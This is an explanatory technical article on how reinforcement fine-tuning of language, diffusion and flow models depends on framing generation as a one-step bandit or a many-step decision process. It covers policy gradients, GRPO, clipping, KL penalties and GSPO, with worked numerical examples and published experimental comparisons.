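# How framing a generator as a decision process shapes what reinforcement fine-tuning optimizes

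## What does it mean to treat a generator as a decision process?

Reinforcement fine-tuning takes a generative model that already works and trains it further on a score for its outputs, such as whether a sum is correct or how well a picture fits its caption. The methods come from reinforcement learning, which researchers developed for controllers, programs that observe a situation, act on it and then observe the result. A generator, meaning any model that produces an output by sampling, simply draws from a probability distribution. So before training starts, someone has to define which part of the sampling procedure is the situation, which part is the act, and where an episode begins and ends. There are several ways to do this for the same model.

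### Three generators

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special end marker. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens,

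$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Anyone who has the model can compute this number exactly.

A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise. Its designers first fix a forward process, which adds a little Gaussian noise to a clean image $x_0$ again and again until only static, $x_T$, remains. A network then learns the reverse process. In the standard set-up, which Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) describe in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, sampling starts from a random $x_T$. Each step draws a slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian whose mean the network predicts and whose width the sampler fixes:

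$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big),$$

with $c$ for the prompt. The probability density of any single step is easy to compute. The density of the finished image is another matter, because a great many noise paths lead to the same $x_0$ and one would have to add them all up. Diffusion training works with a lower bound on its logarithm instead, the ELBO.

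A flow model also travels from noise to image, but along a smooth path. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a version trained on blends of an image $x_0$ and a noise sample $x_T$, $x_t=(1-\tfrac{t}{T})\,x_0+\tfrac{t}{T}\,x_T$. The network learns to predict the velocity $x_T-x_0$ from the blend, and the sampler starts at $x_T$ and steps against that velocity until it reaches $x_0$. This procedure, called ODE sampling, adds no randomness after the first draw, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. Reinforcement learning needs some variety to compare, so *Flow-GRPO* switches to SDE sampling, which adds fresh noise at every step and adjusts the drift so that, in the limit of small steps, the distribution of $x_t$ at each time stays the same.

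### States, actions and episodes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy. The horizon is the number of actions in an episode. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room's temperature, such as 65°F, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The transition rule is the physics of the room, so the thermostat can influence the next temperature but cannot set it directly.

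A contextual bandit is a decision process in which each episode has only one action. The policy receives a context, picks an action and gets a reward, and the episode ends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the language-model version, in which the prompt is the context and each possible response is one action.

Suppose a model answers the prompt "What is 7 + 5?" with "It is 12" in four tokens: "It" (probability 0.5), "is" (0.9), "12" (0.8) and the end marker (1.0). A checker assigns a reward of 1 to a correct answer. Under the one-step framing, the state is the prompt and the action is the entire string, which had probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.36. The reward is 1, the horizon is 1, and the only transition is to the end of the episode.

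In the many-step framing, the first state is the prompt and the first action is the token "It". The transition appends that token, so the next state is the prompt plus "It", and the next action is "is". The horizon is 4 and the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1.

Suppose an image generator receives the prompt "a red bicycle" and runs ten denoising steps, and a scoring model gives the result 0.7. In the bandit framing, the state is the prompt, the action is the finished image $x_0$, the reward is 0.7 and the horizon is 1. In the many-step framing, the state is $(c,t,x_t)$, which contains the prompt, the step counter and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The transition copies that image into the next state and lowers $t$ by one. The reward is 0 for the first nine steps and 0.7 for the last, and the horizon is 10. Black and colleagues introduced both mappings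 for text-to-image models, and *GARDO* (2025) still uses the many-step one for both diffusion and flow models.

An important difference between the two examples is whether the policy's probabilities can be computed. For text they can be under both framings, since the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, but for images they can be only under the many-step framing. The sampler also sets the horizon of the image problem, so the horizon can change while the model stays the same. Liu and colleagues, for example, train with 10 steps and generate with 40.

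### The policy gradient

Whichever framing applies, the basic update rule is the same. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, and $R(\tau)$ for its total reward. Training should raise the expected reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)]$, where the probability of a trajectory with horizon $H$ is

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\rho(s_1)\prod_{k=1}^{H}\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\,P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k).$$

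The obstacle is that $\theta$ sits inside the distribution of the samples. The standard way round it, which Lambert works through in full, uses the identity $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$. Substituting it turns the gradient back into an average over samples, $\nabla J=\mathbb E[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)]$. The logarithm then splits the product into a sum. The starting distribution and the transition rule do not contain $\theta$, so their terms vanish, which leaves

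$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{k=1}^{H}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)\Big].$$

In practice: sample some outputs, score them, and raise the log-probability of each action in proportion to the score.

To apply the formula to a simple case, suppose a model has a single parameter, the log-odds of answering "12" rather than "11", and currently answers "12" a quarter of the time. A small increase in the parameter raises the log-probability of "12" at rate 0.75 and lowers that of "11" at rate 0.25. If the reward is 1 for "12" and 0 for "11", the average update is 0.25 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0 × (−0.25) = 0.1875, which equals the rate at which the probability of a correct answer grows with the parameter.

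The average is right, but single samples are noisy because three times out of four the model answers "11" and learns nothing. Subtracting a **baseline**, a number that does not depend on the action, from every reward can reduce this noise. If the baseline is the average reward of 0.25, a correct sample contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and a wrong one, which previously contributed nothing, contributes (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance drops from about 0.105 to 0.047.

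Reward minus baseline estimates the **advantage**, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. In Lambert's example, two answers score 3 and 1. The baseline is their mean, 2, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. An alternative is to train a second network, called a value function, to predict the final reward from each partial answer, which gives each token its own advantage.

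**GRPO**, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, does without that second network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and measures each against the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If one answer in four is correct, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 have mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four fail, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation is debatable. When half the answers are correct, the advantages are ±1, but when only one in eight is correct, that answer gets +2.65. Lambert describes this as a bias toward prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. The bias is not obviously bad, since a rare success on a hard problem may be the sample most worth learning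 from. The same formula applies to images, with a group of pictures in place of a group of answers and the same advantage for every denoising step of a picture.

### Ratios, clipping and the KL penalty

Sampling is expensive, so engineers often take several gradient steps on one batch; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step, the model no longer matches the one that produced the samples. The **importance ratio** corrects for this:

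$$\rho_k(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

If a token had probability 0.20 when the model sampled it and has 0.25 now, its ratio is 1.25 and its advantage counts for a quarter more. Denoising steps use a ratio of probability densities instead. For a one-pixel image and a step with noise width 0.1, if the old model predicted a mean of 0.30, the sampler drew 0.35, and the updated model predicts 0.32, the draw has become slightly more likely, with a ratio of $e^{0.08}\approx1.08$.

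The framing changes the ratio. Suppose each of the four tokens in "It is 12" has a ratio of 1.1. Each ratio is close to 1 when the tokens are treated as separate actions, but the whole answer treated as one action has a ratio of $1.1^4\approx1.46$.

Large ratios make training unstable, and **clipping** limits their effect. The usual rule, from the algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), maximizes

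$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

Let $\varepsilon=0.2$. An action with advantage +1 and ratio 1.25 yields a clipped objective of min(1.25, 1.2) = 1.2. Raising its probability further would not increase the objective, so its gradient is zero. With this $\varepsilon$, clipping would affect none of the four tokens above, but it would clip the same answer treated as a single action.

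The rule doesn't cap large ratios on bad actions, though. An action with advantage −1 and ratio 1.25 yields min(−1.25, −1.2) = −1.25, which is the unclipped value. The bad action has become more likely, so the update should push it back down. But *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) attributes training collapses observed in GRPO and similar algorithms to the missing cap. GRPO stayed stable when the ratio was also capped at 3 for negative advantages, in runs of one 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset, without the other common safeguard.

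That safeguard is the **KL penalty**, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference, usually the model before fine-tuning. Training then maximizes expected reward minus $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own samples. Suppose the reference gives a correct and a wrong answer equally often, and the trained model gives the correct one 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. If the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, expected reward rises by 0.4. With $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is about 0.04, so the change raises the objective, but with $\beta=2$ the penalty is 0.74 and the change lowers it.

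For a denoising step with Gaussian noise, the divergence is the squared distance between the two predicted means, divided by twice the noise variance. In the one-pixel example, with the old model as the reference, that is 0.0004 / 0.02 = 0.02. Training with the penalty ideally ends at a reward-tilted distribution, which is the reference with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Lambert notes that many recent runs on reasoning problems are done without the penalty.

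### What is odd about these MDPs

In robotics, much of the difficulty lies in the transition rule, because nobody knows exactly how the world will respond. A generator's transition rule is trivial. For text it appends the chosen token, and for images it copies the chosen $x_{t-1}$ forward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that all the randomness in the text process therefore comes from the policy. There are no dynamics to explore, which Kaufmann and colleagues count as the main appeal of the bandit view. A trainer can also stop a half-written answer, save it, and restart from that exact state as often as desired, which is rarely possible with a robot. When a model calls tools, however, search results or program output enter the state from outside, and the process starts to resemble an ordinary MDP.

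The generator also produces its own states. A language model's state is the prompt plus the tokens it has already generated. A diffusion model's states also come from its earlier outputs, apart from the prompt and the initial random noise $x_T$. Training therefore changes how often each state occurs as well as how likely each action is. For example, an update that makes "It" more likely as the first token also makes the state "prompt plus It" more common in the next batch.

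The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer. Standard reinforcement learning discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma<1$ per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first token of a 500-token answer would be credited with less than 1% of the final reward, solely because of its position. Language-model training almost always sets $\gamma=1$ because the score applies to the whole answer.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, conclude from these features that the token-level MDP is effectively a bandit problem. They argue that the state is only a record of past actions and that algorithms such as GRPO spread the final reward evenly over all tokens, so writing an answer amounts to taking one large action. They then reduce GRPO to a kind of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with correct answers weighted up and wrong ones weighted down. In their experiments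 on arithmetic and word problems, this simpler procedure performed about as well as GRPO.

The argument is convincing for the setting it assumes: right-or-wrong rewards, equal credit for every token, no KL penalty, and ratios that stay inside the clipping range. With a value function or rewards for intermediate steps, tokens would no longer get equal credit, and with tool outputs, the claim about states would no longer hold. Even in the assumed setting, the word "disguise" seems a bit strong. The expected reward is the same under both framings, as Black and colleagues show for images, but the ratio, the clip and often the KL penalty apply per action. The example of four tokens at 1.1 shows that what counts as an action determines which updates clipping blocks.

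### The framings in use

A single action can be as small as a token, as large as a whole answer, or a segment in between. Kaufmann and colleagues define a segment as a continuous run of steps within a trajectory. For text, a segment might be a sentence or one step of a proof.

Diffusion language models, described by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, start from a fully masked sequence and fill in its positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Each round can be treated as an action. Many different filling orders can produce the same text, so its probability is no longer a simple product over tokens. *dVLA-RL* (2026) starts from this difficulty. It trains robot controllers that generate each movement through a short unmasking chain, and it treats the whole chain as happening within one decision of the robot, so one decision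 process is nested inside another.

A designer can also freeze the generator and train a separate policy to pick the starting noise $x_T$. If the sampler is deterministic, this choice determines the output, and the entire generator becomes part of the environment. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) instead draws all the noise in advance and includes it in the state, which makes the denoising pass a deterministic policy. The same random numbers can therefore be an action or part of a state, depending on what the designer wants to train.

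| Framing | State | Action | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output | Prompt | The complete text or image | 1 |
| Token | Prompt and tokens so far | Next token | Number of tokens |
| Segment | Prompt and segments so far | Next run of tokens | Number of segments |
| Denoising step | Prompt, step counter $t$, noisy image $x_t$ | Next image $x_{t-1}$ | Number of denoising steps, $T$ |
| Unmasking step | Prompt, step counter, partly masked text | Tokens for the positions filled in this round | Number of rounds |
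| Initial noise | Prompt | Starting noise $x_T$ | 1 |

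## Do one-step and many-step framings optimize the same objective?

One-step and many-step framings mostly optimize the same objective. If the reward comes only at the end of an episode and training does not discount it, the expected reward of a whole output equals the expected total reward of the steps that produce it. If every update also uses fresh samples from the current model (on-policy training), the two framings give the same gradient on each sample for text models, but only on average for diffusion models.

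### Why the expected reward is the same

With a single final reward $R$, the many-step framing adds up 0, 0, …, 0 and $R$, which is just $R$. A text answer $y$ and its sequence of tokens are the same object, so an average over trajectories is an average over answers:

$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{H} r(s_k,a_k)\Big]=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

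Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out the equality of the one-step and many-step objectives for language models. Black and colleagues get the same equality for images, assuming a fixed sampler. Many denoising paths can end in the same $x_0$, but they all earn the same reward, so only the total probability of $x_0$ matters. *ArCHer* (2024) extends the equality to conversations, where an agent's policy has the same value whether each utterance or each token counts as an action, provided that external rewards arrive at the ends of utterances.

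### Two tokens

Suppose a model writes two tokens, each either A or B. The answer "AB" earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0. The model currently chooses A or B with equal probability at each step, so the expected reward is 1/4. Let $u$ be the log-odds of starting with A, and $v$ the log-odds of B after an A. At a probability of 1/2, a small increase in an option's log-odds raises its log-probability at rate 1/2 and lowers the alternative's at the same rate.

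In the one-step framing, "AB" is one action with log-probability log(1/2) + log(1/2). The gradient of this log-probability with respect to $(u,v)$ is (1/2, 1/2), and the reward multiplies it by 1. The other three answers have zero reward, so they add nothing to the update. Since "AB" is sampled a quarter of the time, the average update is (1/8, 1/8).

In the many-step framing, the first action of "AB" contributes (1/2, 0) and the second contributes (0, 1/2). These add up to the same vector as in the one-step framing, so the average is again (1/8, 1/8). Differentiating the expected reward directly gives the same answer. The expected reward is the probability of A times the probability of B after A, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

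Nothing here depends on the answer having two tokens. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so

$$R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=R\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

for every single sample. Subtracting the same baseline from $R$ on both sides preserves the equality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the whole-answer estimator in exactly this form, and adds that one final reward still leaves it unclear which tokens were responsible.

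### Diffusion models pay for the path

For a diffusion model, the one-step gradient needs $\nabla\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$, the gradient of the finished image's log-probability. Statisticians call such a gradient a **score**, which is unrelated to the score a reward model assigns. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats this score's lack of a closed form as the basic obstacle of the field. The many-step framing avoids this obstacle by using the score of the whole path $x_{0:T}=(x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T)$, which is a sum of computable terms, one per denoising step.

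A standard identity connects the two:

$$\nabla\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\;\big|\;x_0,c\big].$$

To derive it, we write $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$ as the integral of $p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)$ over the noisy images, differentiate using $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, and divide by $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$. The factor $p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)/p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$ inside the integral is the probability of a path given its final image. *Score Function Features for Discriminative Learning* (2014) states the same identity for any model with hidden variables, which here are the noisy images.

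So the output's score is the path's score averaged over all the paths that could have led to that output. The reward depends only on the output and the prompt, so multiplying by it changes nothing in the argument, and the two gradient estimates have the same mean. They do not have the same spread. Let $g_{\text{path}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ be the reward times the respective scores. By the law of total variance, in any direction of parameter space,

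$$\mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{path}})=\mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{out}})+\mathbb E\big[r(x_0,c)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\nabla\log p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\mid x_0,c)\big].$$

The last term cannot be negative. *FEROM* (2026) proves this for diffusion language models, where the path is the order in which the model reveals the tokens, and the same algebra applies to images. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) used the idea earlier in ordinary control problems. If the environment responds only to some function of the action, the score of that function's value gives a less noisy estimate than the score of the full action.

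A small example shows where the extra noise comes from. Suppose the first denoising step leads to one of two intermediate images, L or R, with equal probability, and that from either one the second step produces a good image half the time. A good image earns a reward of 1, and any other image earns 0. Let $u$ be the log-odds of L. Changing $u$ doesn't change how often good images occur, so the output's score for $u$ is zero and the one-step estimate is always zero. The many-step estimate is +1/2 when a good image came through L, −1/2 when it came through R, and zero when the image isn't good. It averages zero, with a variance of 1/8. In a finite batch, the update can therefore push the model toward L or R even though both lead to good images equally often.

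The two variances are equal when, for every output with nonzero reward, all paths to that output have the same score. Left-to-right text meets this condition because a finished token sequence has only one path. For images, the inequality does not determine the size of the gap, which depends on how much the scores vary among paths to the same image. In continuous time, most of the path estimator's variance comes from an Itô integral, which is roughly a long sum of random increments. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* replaces this integral with an ordinary one that has the same expectation and a smaller variance.

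### The argument of "RL in Name Only?"

If a language model's token process and the bandit have the same objective and even the same sample gradients, then perhaps the token process adds nothing. This is the view of Samineni and colleagues, and their reduction of GRPO to supervised fine-tuning takes little algebra. Once they drop the KL penalty, citing other work that found little effect from it, and set clipping aside, they can move each answer's advantage outside the sum over its tokens. With a reward of 1 or 0, all correct answers to a prompt then share one weight and all wrong answers share another. The weights depend only on the prompt's success rate $p$ in the group. From the definition of GRPO's advantage, they are

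$$A^{+}=\sqrt{\tfrac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A^{-}=-\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}}.$$

When one answer in four is correct, the advantages are +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each incorrect one. Samineni and colleagues replace both values with a constant 0.5 and call the result filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. Each round samples five answers per prompt from the current model and discards the group if all five are right or all five are wrong. The method keeps importance ratios and clipping, so it differs considerably from ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset.

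They compared it with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on Countdown, a game of combining three or four numbers to reach a target. They also ran versions that learn only from correct answers or only from wrong ones. Accuracy on the test problems, in percent:

| Model and task | GRPO | Correct and wrong | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
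| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-math-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 82.4 | 83.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1 | 91.5 | – | – |

On GSM8K the first two columns are close throughout. PPO, which trains a value function and so can give each token its own advantage, also scored within two points of both on the two largest models (81.9 and 91.8). But GSM8K is a weak test of whether methods differ, since even the wrong-only version does well there on both small models. Countdown separates them more. Its 5.5-point gap on the 1.5-billion-parameter model is more than twice the sampling error for about 1,000 test problems. One transfer result also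 doesn't fit "comparable" very well. On MATH-500, a harder math test, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 34.0 after GRPO on GSM8K and 49.4 after the filtered method.

### Which assumptions do the work?

The algebra is correct, but it depends less on the unusual structure of language-model MDPs than the paper suggests. The transition rule drops out of the basic policy gradient in any MDP. A robot trained with REINFORCE, the 1992 algorithm that applies that formula directly, therefore also does weighted imitation of its own actions, even though its states are not just records of those actions. For image models, *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) shows that the on-policy version of Black and colleagues' algorithm has the same gradient as weighted likelihood training on the sampled denoising steps. The reduction to supervised learning therefore comes from spreading credit evenly across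 steps, while the deterministic, append-only states only make the bandit description exact.

Conversely, one could equally call the method that Samineni and colleagues use a policy gradient with a constant baseline. Its weights are +0.5 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, which is what a reward of 1 or 0 gives after subtracting a baseline of 1/2. Learning only from correct answers corresponds to a baseline of 0, and learning only from wrong answers to a baseline of 1. With fresh samples and no length weighting, all three baselines push the model in the same expected direction on any one prompt, the one that raises $p$. GRPO does too, for large groups. Discarding uniform groups changes the size of the expected push but not its direction.

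The methods differ in how heavily they weight each prompt and how noisy their estimates are, and these differences matter a great deal. The wrong-only method has the right expected direction but still scored 0.0 on Countdown. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer doesn't specify which other answers should become more likely, and a finite sample may not determine this. The runs also split each batch of 64 into mini-batches of 8, so the later updates used slightly stale samples.

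### Replies and related experiments

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested how much fresh samples matter by training Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic task in which the model filters and transforms a range of integers and reports a single number. GRPO sampled from the current model at each of 300 steps. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning sampled once from the base model, kept the correct samples, and trained on them for several epochs. Both methods used the same prompts and answer checker, but Chaudhry ran a hyperparameter search, of 27 runs, only for rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

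GRPO reached 77.8% on the main comparison and the rival method 66.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 67.3%. On two other prompt sets, the gaps were 8.4 and 9.2 points. Letting the rival method resample from its current model for three rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The remaining 70% combines the effects of learning from wrong answers, comparing answers within groups, resampling more often, using a higher learning rate and using more samples, which the experiment cannot separate. The rival method's training data may have contributed to its lower score. With prompts of mixed difficulty, only 595 of its 7,961 correct samples came from hard problems, where GRPO gained most.

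Chaudhry does not take this result as a refutation, because Samineni and colleagues resample throughout training. That seems right. The result does rule out a looser reading of their paper, that any fine-tuning on checked answers would do as well as GRPO. Another finding supports their suspicion that this training mostly sharpens existing abilities. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98.0% of a 100-problem subset, while the GRPO models solved about 96%.

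The evidence on whether learning from wrong answers helps is mixed. Chaudhry cites Xiong and colleagues (2025), who found that learning only from correct answers was competitive with GRPO, and Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that only penalizing wrong answers often matched it. Zhu and colleagues also found that only rewarding correct answers improved the first attempt but reduced the number of problems solved over many attempts. *Aletheia* (2026) removed components of GRPO while training code verifiers with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Among methods that used only correct answers, sampling from the current model beat using a fixed set by 13.6% for the smallest verifier and 8.6% for the largest. But in these experiments, keeping wrong answers mattered more than training fully on-policy, since a partly on-policy version of GRPO that kept them beat the fully on-policy, correct-only method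 at every size.

Another check is to train with random rewards. If the reward is unrelated to the answer, the expected policy gradient is zero under both framings, and accuracy should stay flat. Samineni and colleagues cite reports of Qwen models improving under random rewards as a sign that advantages need not be precise. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues attribute the effect to the algorithm instead. In their tests, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other samples in the group as its baseline, but changed under PPO and GRPO, which they describe as heuristic policy gradients. In Chaudhry's one GRPO run with random rewards, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%, so random rewards do not reliably improve accuracy.

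### Where the equivalence breaks

The two framings most often stop being equivalent when training reuses samples. Suppose an update raises both probabilities in the two-token example from 0.5 to 0.6, so the expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.36. Weighting the old samples by the ratio for the whole answer gives exactly this value, 0.25 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 0.36. Token-level methods in effect add the separate changes, which gives 0.25 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.35. For this reason, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the token-level objective as a first-order approximation, and *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that its gradient is exact only at the model that produced the samples. The error is small here but grows with the length of the answer and the size of the update.

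Clipping also changes the effect of the baseline. Han and Hu show that once clipping alters the ratios, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update as well as the noise. Taking one gradient step per batch does not avoid all of these effects because, as Lambert explains, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters.

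Step-level credit uses the expected reward after each token, which the bandit framing doesn't represent. In the bandit framing with a baseline of 1/4, both tokens of the answer "AA" get an advantage of −1/4, although starting with A was the right choice. An exact value function puts the expected reward at 1/4 before the first token and 1/2 after an A, so the first token gets +1/4 and the second −1/2. The average gradient is still (1/8, 1/8), but the two methods give different gradients for individual samples, and errors in the value function can also change the average.

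*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) makes a stronger case for the token-level framing. When only whole answers are rewarded, its learner must try every possible response, and the number of responses grows exponentially with length. With token-level rewards, the number it must try usually has a much smaller exponent. This advantage comes from the additional rewards, which are still missing if a problem with one final reward is merely relabeled as a many-step problem.

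For diffusion models, implementations of the one-step framing usually optimize its objective only approximately. Black and colleagues' one-step method weights the ordinary denoising loss by reward. That loss comes from a bound on the log-likelihood, and they say the method optimizes the expected reward only "very approximately". A KL penalty can also make the two framings optimize different objectives. Two models may produce the same images by different denoising paths, and a penalty on each step counts that difference, unlike a penalty on the finished images.

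Discounting changes the objective because it makes longer correct answers worth less than shorter ones, while the bandit framing values all correct answers equally. Dividing each answer's loss by its length, as standard GRPO does, reweights the gradient without changing the rewards, so the gradient no longer matches that of the expected reward.

Finally, both framings assume a fixed sampler, and the expected reward they share is defined only for that sampler. Chaudhry trained on answers sampled at temperature 1 but reported the main results with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning barely changed greedy accuracy but raised sampled accuracy from 42.5% to 51–54%. Better formatting may explain that gain, since rewarding format alone raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%.

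## What changes when a language model's action is a token, a segment or a whole answer?

When training reuses samples, its updates need importance ratios. The number of tokens each ratio covers is a design choice, and it also determines how much text clipping removes at a time. A separate choice is the state, which is how much of the earlier text the model can read when it picks the next token. Changing the state alters both the answers and how training weights them.

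### Three ratios

PPO and GRPO compute one importance ratio, $\rho_i$, for each token $i$ of an answer $y$ with $n$ tokens. The ratio for the whole answer is the product of these:

$$\rho_{\text{seq}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed an algorithm, GSPO, that takes the $n$-th root of the product:

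$$s=\big(\rho_{\text{seq}}\big)^{1/n}=\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\rho_i\Big).$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The root keeps long and short answers on the same numerical scale.

If an update makes every token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely, each token's probability ratio is 1.01. This is below a clipping limit of 1.2, so token-level clipping has no effect. The ratio for the whole answer is $1.01^{500}\approx145$. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.01.

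Of the three, only the full product is an exact correction. When each old answer's reward is weighted by $\rho_{\text{seq}}$, the average is the expected reward of the current model. A token ratio corrects for the choice of that token but not for the changed probability of the text before it. In the example, the current model is about 143 times as likely as the old one to write the first 499 tokens, but the last token's weight is still 1.01.

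The full ratio is exact, but its variance grows with the length of the answer. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The full ratio then has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 0.22 across 500-token answers. Across 10,000-token answers the variance is about 54, and a batch of 1,000 old answers carries roughly as much information as 18 fresh ones. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) places the token ratio and the full ratio at opposite ends of a trade-off between bias and variance. GSPO's ratio varies less than the full ratio but is still biased. The paper proposes a cumulative token ratio, which is meant to be unbiased and to vary less than the full ratio.

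### GSPO

GSPO gives each answer one ratio, one clipping decision and the same group-based advantage $A$ as GRPO. Clipping aside, an answer contributes the following to the gradient:

$$\text{GRPO: }\ \frac{A}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}),\qquad \text{GSPO: }\ \frac{A}{n}\,s\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

GRPO gives the tokens in an answer different weights, while GSPO gives them all the same weight. Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapses they saw in GRPO training to the unequal weights, because the noise these introduce builds up over a long answer. They also argue that a token's importance ratio cannot correct for the difference between the old and new policies, because it uses only one sample from each next-token distribution. In their view, the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward, which is the whole answer.

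The single-draw argument isn't very convincing. Each GSPO ratio also rests on a single draw, one whole answer, and importance sampling gets its accuracy from averaging over the batch. The matching argument would favor the full product of token ratios, which GSPO doesn't use.

The experimental evidence for GSPO is stronger. Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four updates per batch. They clipped GSPO's ratio outside 0.9997 to 1.0004 and GRPO's outside 0.8 to 1.27, a range they had tuned carefully. For the same compute, GSPO reached a higher training reward and scored higher on AIME 2024, a math competition, and on two programming benchmarks. Qwen, the Alibaba language-model team that developed GSPO, says the method contributed to the performance of its Qwen3 Instruct, Coder and Thinking models.

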